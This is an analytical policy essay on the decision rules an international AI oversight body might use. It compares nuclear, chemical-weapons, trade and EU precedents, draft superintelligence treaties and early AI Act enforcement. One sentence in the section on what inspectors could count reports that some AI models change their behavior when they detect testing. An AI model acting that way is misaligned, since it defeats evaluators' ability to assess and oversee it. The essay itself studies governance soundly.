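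The scientific panel released its first assessment in July 2026. Accascina, a former UN development official, complained that month that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work. He proposed a small UN evaluation unit that laboratories would admit voluntarily, as they already admit British and American government testers. Such a unit would be the weakest form of the first position, because a laboratory could end the investigation by withdrawing its consent.

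### Belfield's International AI Agency

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, supplied some of the detail that the calls of 2023 lacked. His International AI Agency would have the IAEA's three main tasks: developing safeguards, monitoring compliance with them, and spreading the benefits of the technology. Like the IAEA, it would both promote and police the industry. It would monitor companies and their data centers directly and might eventually inspect them.

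Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases out of work that governments have already begun.

1. National AI safety institutes test the newest models.
2. The institutes share data and methods through an international network.
3. Governments turn the methods they agree on into common safeguards at a series of AI summits, ideally with a permanent secretariat.
4. Monitoring begins with simple checks, such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised, and moves on to remote checks of how chips are being used.
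5. Inspectors visit the largest data centers, perhaps only to examine randomly chosen chips for signs of tampering.

The second phase has since run into trouble. The United States withdrew from joint testing commitments, and Rost describes the network's coordinating role as increasingly nominal.

Governments, not the agency, would impose the penalty through a separate pact, the Secure Chips Agreement, which Belfield models on the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. Belfield argues that a country could not avoid the penalty by stockpiling chips, because each generation is soon out of date. The pact would need few active members, since the companies that matter are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

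This link gives the agency's findings more force than the IAEA's usually have, but it weakens one argument for the first position. If a country can lose its supply of chips over a bad report, it has almost as much reason to keep inspectors out as it would if the inspectors could punish it themselves. Much then depends on who declares a country non-compliant, which Belfield does not settle. The exporting governments keep the final decision if they vote on it, but if they must follow the agency's verdict, its staff in effect impose the penalty.

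### The International Superintelligence Agency

People who want to stop the most advanced AI development have proposed a more complete design. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The book's website offers an example treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose drafters call many of its numbers best guesses.

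The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the usual three organs (*Article III*). Every member would have one vote in the Conference of the Parties, which would determine overall policy, adopt the budget and consider compliance cases brought by the Executive Council. The Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the Conference would elect the other ten by region for two-year terms. A Technical Secretariat would track chips, verify how their owners use them and monitor restrictions on research.

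The five permanent members would keep their seats but lose their veto. The Council would need a two-thirds vote to appoint or recall the Director-General and a majority for every other decision. In an emergency, the Director-General could change some technical limits for thirty days before the Council had to vote.

Under *Article X*, a member that suspected a secret training run in another could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspect site. The secretariat's own analysis, drawing on government intelligence and whistleblower tips, could also prompt the Council to consider one. A majority of the Council would have to approve the inspection.

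Once the agency called for the inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles as they left. The agency could carry out up to 20 such inspections a year in each member's territory, unless a majority of the Council changed the limit. To protect the host's secrets, inspectors would pass on to the Council only information relevant to the treaty.

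These rules give governments control over the investigation as well as the response. IAEA staff make routine inspections without a vote, but in this design a Council majority that preferred not to know could stop staff from visiting a suspect site. This weakens the case for the first position, which relies on independent fact-finding. Both the accuser and the host must also approve the inspection team. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should make it harder to use the approval requirement to delay an inspection, though a host could still cause delays by approving very few people.

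The staff would have more freedom with declared models. Under *Article XIII*, the agency could require tests of any model that a member had trained within the treaty's limits, and it would choose the methods. Its officials would run the tests at the agency's facilities or at data centers it monitored. Governments might receive a summary of the results but would not get access to one another's models.

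The treaty's dispute procedure comes largely from the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the notes on the procedure, a member would have five days to answer a request for clarification, half the time the convention allows. The Council could then recommend remedies, including sanctions, and could take the case to the United Nations. If it asked the Security Council for binding sanctions, the five permanent members would regain their veto.

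A closely related draft gives two governments much more control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a council that starts with only the United States and China. Both must agree before it acts, and either can veto the technical staff's decisions. Inspectors from each country would also have to approve every medium-sized training run in person. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, want to centralize only the functions that cannot work any other way and let the two powers verify everything else for themselves. But the technical staff could order a pause in a training run that shows worrying capabilities, subject to the veto, apparently because the researchers thought somebody should be able to act before the council met.

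### What inspectors could count

Critics of these designs say that the IAEA's methods do not suit AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, many of which raise the same difficulties. Nuclear inspectors track a physical material, whereas AI is software that changes quickly and spreads easily. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, but private companies lead in AI. Hiroshima also gave governments a shared reason to act, and they have no comparable agreement about the risks of AI. The United Nations advisory body also said that weaponized AI, unlike nuclear weapons, will probably be inexpensive to build and easy to hide.

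The main reply is that inspectors can count the hardware. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity and thousands of specialized chips, which few companies make. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three producers, while each item that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so inspectors could ignore almost every computer in the world. A useful registry could begin with reports from six companies. Private ownership also looks more manageable, because governments would need to regulate only the five to ten largest developers and could make their access to chips depend on cooperation.

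Scher and colleagues show how a limit on hardware could support a limit on training. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. The 10²⁴ limit is strict, since some models already released by 2025 took four or five times as much computation to train. They would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a secret run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take four years.

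The comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Hatz reports that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing a trained model has no nuclear equivalent. Once the model's numerical weights are public, anyone can copy them, and counting the chips that produced them no longer contains the risk. She still defends the analogy as a source of concepts, warnings and ambitious ideas, even where the IAEA would be a poor template. She considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

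Rost's more fundamental objection is that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being able to build a bomb, but nobody can count an AI model's capabilities. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some models change their behavior when they detect that they are being tested. The first position, like the trustee model, therefore works better with a fixed limit on training than with judgments about whether a model is dangerous.

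Even a reliable chip count becomes less useful as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, it would fall by a factor of 81, and the secret run that now takes 16 chips four years would take them about 18 days. The agency would have to keep lowering its limits and monitoring smaller groups of chips, until ordinary computers became a concern. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well. Inspectors could not detect this research by counting chips, so governments would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services to enforce the restrictions.

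## Second position: the body acts unless governments object

Under the first position, an accused government gains from delay. The nuclear agency's Board could wait 15 months to report Iran's breach, because nothing happened until a majority voted. The second position also leaves the final decision with governments, but a measure the staff propose takes effect unless enough governments vote against it before a deadline.

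### The case for making governments object

Governments often abstain for reasons unrelated to the merits of a case, which helps the accused under an approval rule. Under an objection rule, the accused needs allies to vote against the body's action by a fixed date, usually on the record. Some governments that would be willing to abstain will not cast that vote.

Supporters also point out that governments can still correct a serious mistake by the staff, which they could not do if the body decided alone. This is easier when fewer governments have to object and they have more time to do it. If the deadline is only a few hours, delegates may not reach their ministers in time.

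The objection rule also relates to Majone's problem of credible commitment, because a government that accepts it before anyone knows who will offend first makes it harder for itself and other governments to be lenient later.

The drawback is that the staff's errors also take effect when the council is too distracted to object.

### Restrictions and permissions

An objection rule favors whatever the staff propose, so its effect on safety depends on what they propose. If they propose to close a site or send inspectors, that happens even if the council stays silent. But suppose a laboratory applies to start a large training run, the staff recommend a license, and the council is too divided to respond. The run then starts under an objection rule, whereas it would have to wait under an approval rule.

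European banking law applies the rule to licenses. When a company applies to open a bank in the euro area, the national supervisor, if satisfied, sends a draft license to the European Central Bank (ECB). The license takes effect unless the ECB objects within ten working days, a period it can extend once. This is reasonable for banks, because the applicant deserves an answer and supervisors can withdraw the license later. The rule is much harder to defend for AI models, because anyone can copy a model once its weights are public.

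A cautious designer would therefore choose the rule for each type of act, letting inspections and restrictions take effect unless governments object but requiring their approval for permissions. Expiry dates complicate this. If a ban on some kind of training lapses after a month unless the council renews it, the council can end the ban by doing nothing, even if the ban first took effect because no one objected. The ban would stay in force without further votes if it were set to last until the council voted to lift it.

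### Two inspection rules

Two arms control treaties of the 1990s set opposite defaults for inspections that one member requests in another's territory. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The Director-General checks that the request is in order and begins preparations. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the inspectors' arrival.

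The Executive Council can stop the inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request, but only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31. Neither the government requesting the inspection nor the one to be inspected takes part in the decision. If both have seats on the council, 31 of the other 39 members must vote against the inspection, so it goes ahead if at least nine of them abstain or don't vote.

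Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, an on-site inspection would need approval from the treaty's council. The treaty is not in force, because several of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. The council would have 51 members and 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favor. Here too, the accuser and the accused may speak but not vote. If both have seats, 20 of the remaining 49 members can prevent the inspection by not voting in favor.

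| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear test ban |
|---|---|---|
| Size of council | 41 | 51 |
| Deciding vote | 31 votes stop the inspection | 30 votes start the inspection |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Result if nobody votes | Inspection goes ahead | No inspection |
| Accuser and accused | Neither votes | Neither votes |

Suppose two-fifths of the members of each council favor an inspection, one-fifth oppose it and the rest abstain. The chemical weapons inspection goes ahead, because blocking it takes 31 objections and only about 8 members object. The nuclear inspection fails because it needs 30 votes in favor and gets about 20.

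The test-ban treaty sets different defaults for different decisions about an inspection, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organization set up to run the ban. The inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days of its approving the inspection. They may then continue unless a majority of all council members, or 26, votes within 72 hours to stop them. They need 26 votes in favor to drill or to stay beyond the normal 60 days. If they recommend ending the inspection early, it ends unless 34 members vote to continue. The governments that negotiated the treaty kept close control over the start of an inspection and its most intrusive steps, but made a routine inspection hard to interrupt once it was under way.

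The chemical weapons rule is also limited, because governments accepted an objection rule for finding the facts but kept an approval rule for the response. The objection rule gets inspectors to the site, where the host may still protect sensitive installations and propose alternatives to full access. After the visit, the council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the host has broken the convention. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that the council's ordinary decisions on matters of substance need two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. He adds that, according to legal commentators, the council can vote because suspected breaches call for prompt decisions and a consensus requirement could easily block them.

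### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No government has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused another member of cheating but made no request. Trapp and Tang (2021), in *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, note that no government requested one over Syria either, even after new reports of chemical attacks there in 2014. Britain did not request one after the 2018 poisoning of Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, which it blamed on Russia.

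Trapp and Tang suggest that the political threshold for making a request may be too high. A request is an open accusation of cheating, and some countries have described it as a last resort. The organization had also long decided by consensus, which does not suit a procedure built for quick votes. Governments may also have worried about the implied link to sanctions. The convention requires the accuser to supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source.

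A more favorable explanation is that the threat of inspection deters violations even if no one carries it out. The convention's drafters intended challenge inspections to deter secret programs at undeclared sites. They may have deterred some governments, but this is hard to confirm because a violation that nobody attempted leaves no evidence. They did not deter Syria, which joined in 2013. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, inspectors confirmed in May 2026 the discovery of dozens of chemical munitions that Assad had hidden from them.

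Governments may also have preferred other methods. Britain asked the OPCW for technical help identifying the Salisbury poison. In April 2018, a week after a chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. One was the Barzah research center near Damascus, where OPCW inspectors had seen nothing inconsistent with the convention on their most recent visit, in November 2017. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that the three governments should have asked for an inspection instead.

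The history of Barzah also gives reason to doubt that inspectors would have found much. The OPCW was already inspecting the center under a special decision of its council. Syria received notice of the first visit on January 19, 2017, postponed it on security grounds, and let the team in on February 25. Greengarden points out that this left time to move or hide any chlorine. The rules for a challenge inspection allow far less warning, but inspectors cannot force their way in, and Syria could have raised the same security concerns. An accuser also has to consider that an inspection that finds nothing helps the accused.

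These explanations are hard to separate, but none has much to do with the council's vote. Finding 31 governments to stop an inspection over Syria or Salisbury would have been very difficult, yet the accusing governments never requested one. An objection rule cannot overcome governments' reluctance to act if a government must first request the action.

A stronger version of the second position would let the staff start an inspection themselves. The OPCW's Director-General came close in 2014 by negotiating a fact-finding mission with the Syrian government, and the council endorsed the mission afterward. It depended on Syria's cooperation, and its mandate let it establish whether someone had used chemical weapons, but not who had. Governments still prefer such routes. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain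 accused Russia of using banned chemicals in Ukraine and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible as the next step.

### Trade rulings and the missing judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has used an objection rule far more often. Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if every government accepted it, so the loser could block it. Under the WTO's rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Members have never rejected a ruling this way. The same rule applies when a winner asks for permission to retaliate against a loser that will not comply.

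That rule does not cover appointments to the Appellate Body, which governments created to hear appeals. They appoint its seven judges by consensus, and three judges hear each appeal. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their mandate and missing their deadlines, and from 2017 it refused to agree to new appointments. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, which left too few to hear a new appeal.

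This restored much of the power that losing governments had given up in 1995. A losing government can still appeal, and the members cannot adopt the ruling until the appeal ends, which cannot happen while there are no judges. The European Union, China and other members set up a substitute appeal process in 2020, but it binds only those that join.

The WTO's record partly supports the second position, because the objection rule worked as intended for more than twenty years. But one member got around the rule by vetoing appointments, without winning a vote on any ruling. A body that acts unless governments object needs some protection for its senior posts, such as appointment by majority vote or a rule that officials stay until governments agree on a successor.

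### The return of sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the usual effect of a veto in the UN Security Council, so that a veto could bring sanctions back rather than block them. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and in Resolution 2231 the Council ended its earlier sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore them if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new resolution to do so. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a party to the deal notified the Council of a serious failure to comply, the old sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted.

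Such a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. Britain, France or the United States could therefore block it alone and restore the sanctions, even if the other 14 members of the Council wanted to keep them lifted. A Russian or Chinese veto could not help Iran, because it would also block the resolution. This rule is more extreme than any the chemical weapons council uses.

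Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on August 28, 2025. In September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed with four votes in favor. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also failed, and the sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days.

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and skipped its procedure for settling disputes, and so had no right to trigger the clause. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025, as scheduled. The Europeans replied that they had begun the dispute procedure in 2020 and that Iran had far exceeded the deal's limits on uranium enrichment.

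The clause had caused a similar argument in 2020, when the United States, which had left the deal in 2018, tried to restore the sanctions. Most Council members held that a country that had withdrawn could not use the clause, and the sanctions did not return.

In 2025, the deadline kept a few governments from delaying the outcome indefinitely. But an objection rule does not settle who may start the procedure or who decides whether they started it properly. Those questions matter because each government has to enforce the sanctions at home and may decline if it considers them invalid. An AI treaty with a similar clause would need to name someone to decide, before the deadline passed, whether a notification was valid.

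### Bank supervision

The ECB has supervised the largest banks in the euro area since 2014 and makes many decisions about individual banks, such as ordering one to hold more capital. Its Supervisory Board drafts these decisions. The ECB's Governing Council then has at most ten working days to object, or 48 hours in an emergency, and if it does not, the draft is adopted. If it objects, it must give its reasons in writing. The EU introduced this procedure because its treaties do not let a new board make the ECB's final decisions.

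Objections seem to have been very rare, so the procedure shows that an objection rule can handle a steady flow of technical decisions without a debate on each. It is weaker evidence of how governments would behave. The Governing Council consists of the ECB's six executives and the heads of the euro area's national central banks, and EU law forbids them to take instructions from governments. National delegates might object much more often, particularly when the staff wanted to restrict a company from their own country. EU finance ministers adopted an objection rule in 2011 for their votes on fines for excessive budget deficits, and no country has yet paid such a fine.

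### Emergency changes in the MIRI draft agreement

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes in detail how technical staff could act first on AI. Its Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and update the rules under the two-member Executive Council of the United States and China.

Article III sets an objection rule under which either country alone can veto a decision of the technical body. This is almost the same as requiring unanimity, except that the staff do not have to wait for Washington and Beijing to answer before they act.

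That difference matters most in an emergency. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it, and either Council member could block approval.

The draft requires member states to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts. Suppose the staff learn of a new method that makes smaller runs dangerous, and the Director-General issues an emergency order lowering the threshold to 10²¹. If the United States agrees but China never responds, the threshold returns to 10²² after thirty days, and a developer can then carry out a run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP that its government need not report. The emergency order would have delayed that run by a month. The run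 itself would take about a week on 16 H100 chips, the most the draft would allow outside a monitored facility, if they ran at half their rated speed.

The draft does not settle whether the Director-General could issue the same order again when it lapsed. The treaty version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website has the same thirty-day limit but makes an extension easier to get. Its 15-member council would seek consensus for 24 hours and then decide by a majority of those voting. Neither version uses an objection rule for the extension. Under such a rule, an emergency limit would stay in force until the council voted to lift it, but that would mean trusting one official with a power that might last for years.

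The Director-General would serve a four-year term, renewable once, and both Council members would have to agree on the appointment. Another weakness is that either member could leave the post empty by refusing to agree, as has happened with posts at the WTO. Nobody could then use the emergency power, because the draft gives it only to the Director-General.

### Who approves a training run

Article IV sets an approval rule for most permissions. Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the host country would have to report it to the technical body and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility would each have to approve the run in writing. Either could refuse or demand changes, and the run could not start if either failed to reply. This follows the cautious principle for licenses, but the draft sets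 no deadline for the inspectors. The technical body could deny a run if the host withheld data, and inspectors would have to check that the code used only approved techniques, but the draft does not limit their refusals to these grounds. Either power could therefore hold up any other country's research for commercial reasons.

Exceptions to the limits follow a different rule. The technical body could authorize activities that its Director-General considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology, and each exception would stand unless the United States or China vetoed it. Governments would therefore have to object to stop a permission, even for training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest the agreement allows. Either government could block a bad exception, but if neither looked closely, the run would go ahead on one official's judgment.

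The power to pause a run has the opposite problem. If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, the technical body could order a halt, but China and the United States each have a veto and could use it to lift a pause on one of their own laboratories. The other country's inspectors could not easily prevent this, because the draft requires their written approval only before training begins.

### Whether a council member can block an inspection at home

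Article X of the MIRI draft requires the Executive Council's consensus for a challenge inspection. The Council consists of the United States and China, and the draft does not exclude the accused from the vote, so either country could block an inspection of itself or an ally. If American intelligence found signs of a secret data center in China and the United States requested an inspection, China could block it. The duty to open a suspect site within 24 hours would not apply, because it begins only once the Council has called for the inspection.

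Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under their MIRI draft the accused government can stop an inspection alone. Under the convention, stopping one requires the votes of 31 governments other than the accused.

Copying the convention's exclusion clause would not solve the problem. The council has only two members, so excluding both the accuser and the accused would leave nobody to vote, and excluding only the accused would let the accuser approve its own request. The draft allows for a larger council, which would help, but each new member would add another veto as long as the council decides by consensus. The 15-member council in the website's version handles this better because the other members can outvote a host that has a seat.

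The researchers reply that no agreement will work without both powers, and that each will rely mainly on its own intelligence anyway. Under the draft, members may not interfere with one another's satellites and other remote surveillance, and the technical body must pass everything it learns to both governments. So the two countries would know a good deal about each other without any challenge inspections. But intelligence services request inspections precisely when remote evidence is ambiguous, and a veto would leave that ambiguity unresolved.

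Article XI lets the Council find a violation, but if the accused country is a member, it would have to consent to that too. Under Article XII, however, a country with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, as a last resort without the Council's approval. The Council would review whether such an action complied with the article, again by consensus. A government that vetoed an inspection might therefore increase its own risk of attack, and the attacker would be acting on weaker evidence than the inspection could have provided.

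Another solution would be to take these inspections away from the Council. The draft already caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country. The drafters could turn that cap into a quota, letting each power demand up to 20 visits a year to the other's sites without a vote. The United States and Russia accepted a similar arrangement in the New START treaty of 2010, which allowed each side to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. Those inspections covered declared bases, though, and both governments would have to concede considerably more to allow visits to any suspected data center.

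## Third position: the body decides within limits set by treaty

Under the MIRI draft, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory and then veto the finding. People who hold the third position expect any accused government to use such a veto, so they would have governments write the rules into a treaty and an independent body decide each case under those rules. Anyone the body ruled against could appeal to a court.

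### The case for binding decisions

A government that votes on its own case, or on an ally's, has reasons to vote no that are unrelated to the evidence. An objection rule makes blocking harder, but a large enough group of allies can still block a decision. The third position removes the vote and makes the body a trustee in Majone's sense.

Two restraints replace the governments' vote. The treaty limits the body to certain acts in certain circumstances, and judges can annul any act outside those limits.

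Both restraints work best with precise limits, such as a cap on training computation. If the treaty instead lets the body stop any run it considers too dangerous, judges have little to measure the decision against and will probably defer to the body's experts.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a radical version of this design, an International Atomic Development Authority. According to his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that could make bomb material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could do safer work, such as operating research reactors, under license from the authority.

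Baruch wanted the Authority to own dangerous plants partly because this would make inspection easier. If governments may run such plants, an inspector has to work out what each one is for, but if only the Authority may run them, any other plant is itself a violation. Baruch also thought the Authority had to lead the world in nuclear research, or its staff would not recognize misuse.

The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offenses such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a license. Under the UN Charter, any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed such a penalty. Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", mainly because there would be little time to act. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority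 plant might need 12 months or less.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported in a telegram (Smith, 1946). Unlike Gromyko's plan, Baruch's let the United States keep its bombs until the control system was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to accept international control while the Americans were still armed.

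The commission adopted a report based on the American plan on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, recorded that Gromyko accepted majority decisions in the daily work of inspection. But he objected to losing the veto over sanctions, saying this loss would contradict the Charter. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

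The veto clause may not have been the main reason the talks failed, although some delegates privately called it "unrealistic" at the time, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or desirable. If they did not want one, no voting rule would have won them over.

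The plan also left more to governments than its reputation suggests. Under the report the commission adopted, the Authority would have run plants and issued licenses itself, but it would have referred serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly, and the Security Council. Governments would still have chosen the response, though no single government could have blocked it.

### The High Authority and the coal crisis

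Six European countries put the third position into practice in a less dangerous industry. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg agreed to create the European Coal and Steel Community. The nine members of its executive, the High Authority, could not take instructions from any government. The Authority could demand information from coal and steel companies, send inspectors to check it, issue binding decisions and fine companies that disobeyed. Companies and governments could challenge its decisions in the Community's court.

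The High Authority needed the assent of the Council of Ministers, where the six governments sat, for some acts. One was declaring a "manifest crisis", which would let it set production quotas. By 1959 European mines had lost so many customers to oil and imported coal that unsold coal was piling up. The High Authority asked for assent to declare a crisis, and the governments refused.

The governments acted lawfully in refusing the quotas. Quotas would have determined how much each country's mines had to cut production, and the treaty's negotiators had reserved a say in that decision for governments. Still, the High Authority could fine a company on its own but could not act alone in the worst crisis its industry had faced. An AI treaty would have a similar gap if its staff could fine a laboratory for a late report but needed a vote by member states to halt a training run.

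### What an independent body may hand to others

A body that can decide alone may still want to pass some decisions to specialists. The High Authority did this in the 1950s, when scrap metal was scarce. To keep European scrap cheaper than imports, it made all steel companies share the extra cost of the imports. Private agencies in Brussels ran the scheme and set the rate each company paid. The Italian steelmaker Meroni did not pay, and when the High Authority ordered it to, Meroni sued.

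The court annulled the orders in June 1958, even though the Council had given the scrap decision its unanimous assent, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case 10/56 Meroni v High Authority* (1958). Patrin (2021), in *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, explains that the judges went beyond what Meroni had argued and asked whether the High Authority could delegate to private bodies at all. They ruled that it could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" that a court could review strictly against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because the agencies' choices would then replace its own.

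Patrin's research in the court's archives shows that large steel companies mostly managed the agencies, and that Meroni complained the scheme would ruin small producers and leave the market to the big ones. An AI body could face a similar problem, because the laboratories that build frontier models have much of the expertise in testing them. Under the reasoning in *Meroni*, the body could hire outsiders to run its tests but would have to decide for itself which results were acceptable.

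The EU later created many specialized agencies, some with powers that seemed to go beyond what *Meroni* allowed. In 2012 Britain, then a member state, brought a test case against the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to restrict short selling, in which traders sell shares they do not own in the hope that the price will fall. Britain argued that this power gave the agency political discretion. An adviser to the court described the task as weighing the benefits of independent agencies against the danger of "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power", according to European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014).

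Britain lost in January 2014. The judges kept the *Meroni* test but found that ESMA passed it. *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) notes that they began by distinguishing the facts of the two cases: private bodies had run the scrap scheme, whereas EU legislators had created ESMA. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) lists the conditions on ESMA's power:

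- There must be a threat to financial markets or financial stability, with effects across borders.
- National authorities must have failed to act, or their measures must have proved inadequate.
- ESMA must consult the EU's board for systemic financial risk and notify the national authorities concerned.
- It must review each measure at least every three months.

Both rulings concern delegated powers, so they do not limit what a treaty can give a body directly. They also apply only in the EU. But ESMA's conditions would suit an AI body's emergency powers. If a government had not stopped a dangerous training run on its territory, the body could order a temporary halt, and a court could check whether each condition had been met. The first condition would be the hardest to assess, because experts can disagree about whether a model threatens anyone.

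### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act is the closest working example of the third position for frontier AI. It is ordinary EU legislation, but it lets the European Commission decide individual cases, and member governments cannot overrule it. The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control.

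| Power | When the Commission may use it | Role of the board of member states |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | To assess whether a developer is complying | None |
| Evaluate a model | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | The AI Office must consult it first |
| Request corrective measures | Where "necessary and appropriate" | None |
| Order interim measures | In an urgent case, on first evidence of an infringement | None |
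| Impose a fine | If the developer broke the rules intentionally or through negligence | Receives information afterward, "as appropriate" |

In the Commission's published text of the Act, Article 91 requires each demand for information to state its purpose, its deadline and the possible fines. Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. Corrective measures under Article 93 range from reducing a risk to withdrawing the model from the EU market. If a developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

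Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

In July 2026 the Commission set out its procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Evaluators may ask for every level of access that a developer's employees have, including access to the model's weights, and may require the developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before the Commission can impose a fine.

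The same regulation lets the Commission issue an interim order keeping a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This is the Commission's fastest power and perhaps its most vulnerable in court. The Act's articles on information, evaluation, corrective measures and fines do not mention interim orders, so a developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power the Act does not contain. The regulation also sets no end date for interim orders, whereas three-month reviews helped ESMA win its case.

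Governments have little control over individual cases. The European AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the Commission describes it as a "key advisory body". Under Article 65, the AI Office attends without a vote but serves as the board's secretariat and prepares its agenda. Governments have more influence over general procedures, since a committee of national officials gave its opinion on the July regulation before the Commission adopted it.

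They can also change the law together with the European Parliament, and did so in 2026 with a package known as the AI omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The omnibus seems to have left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models unchanged.

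### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Some requests asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

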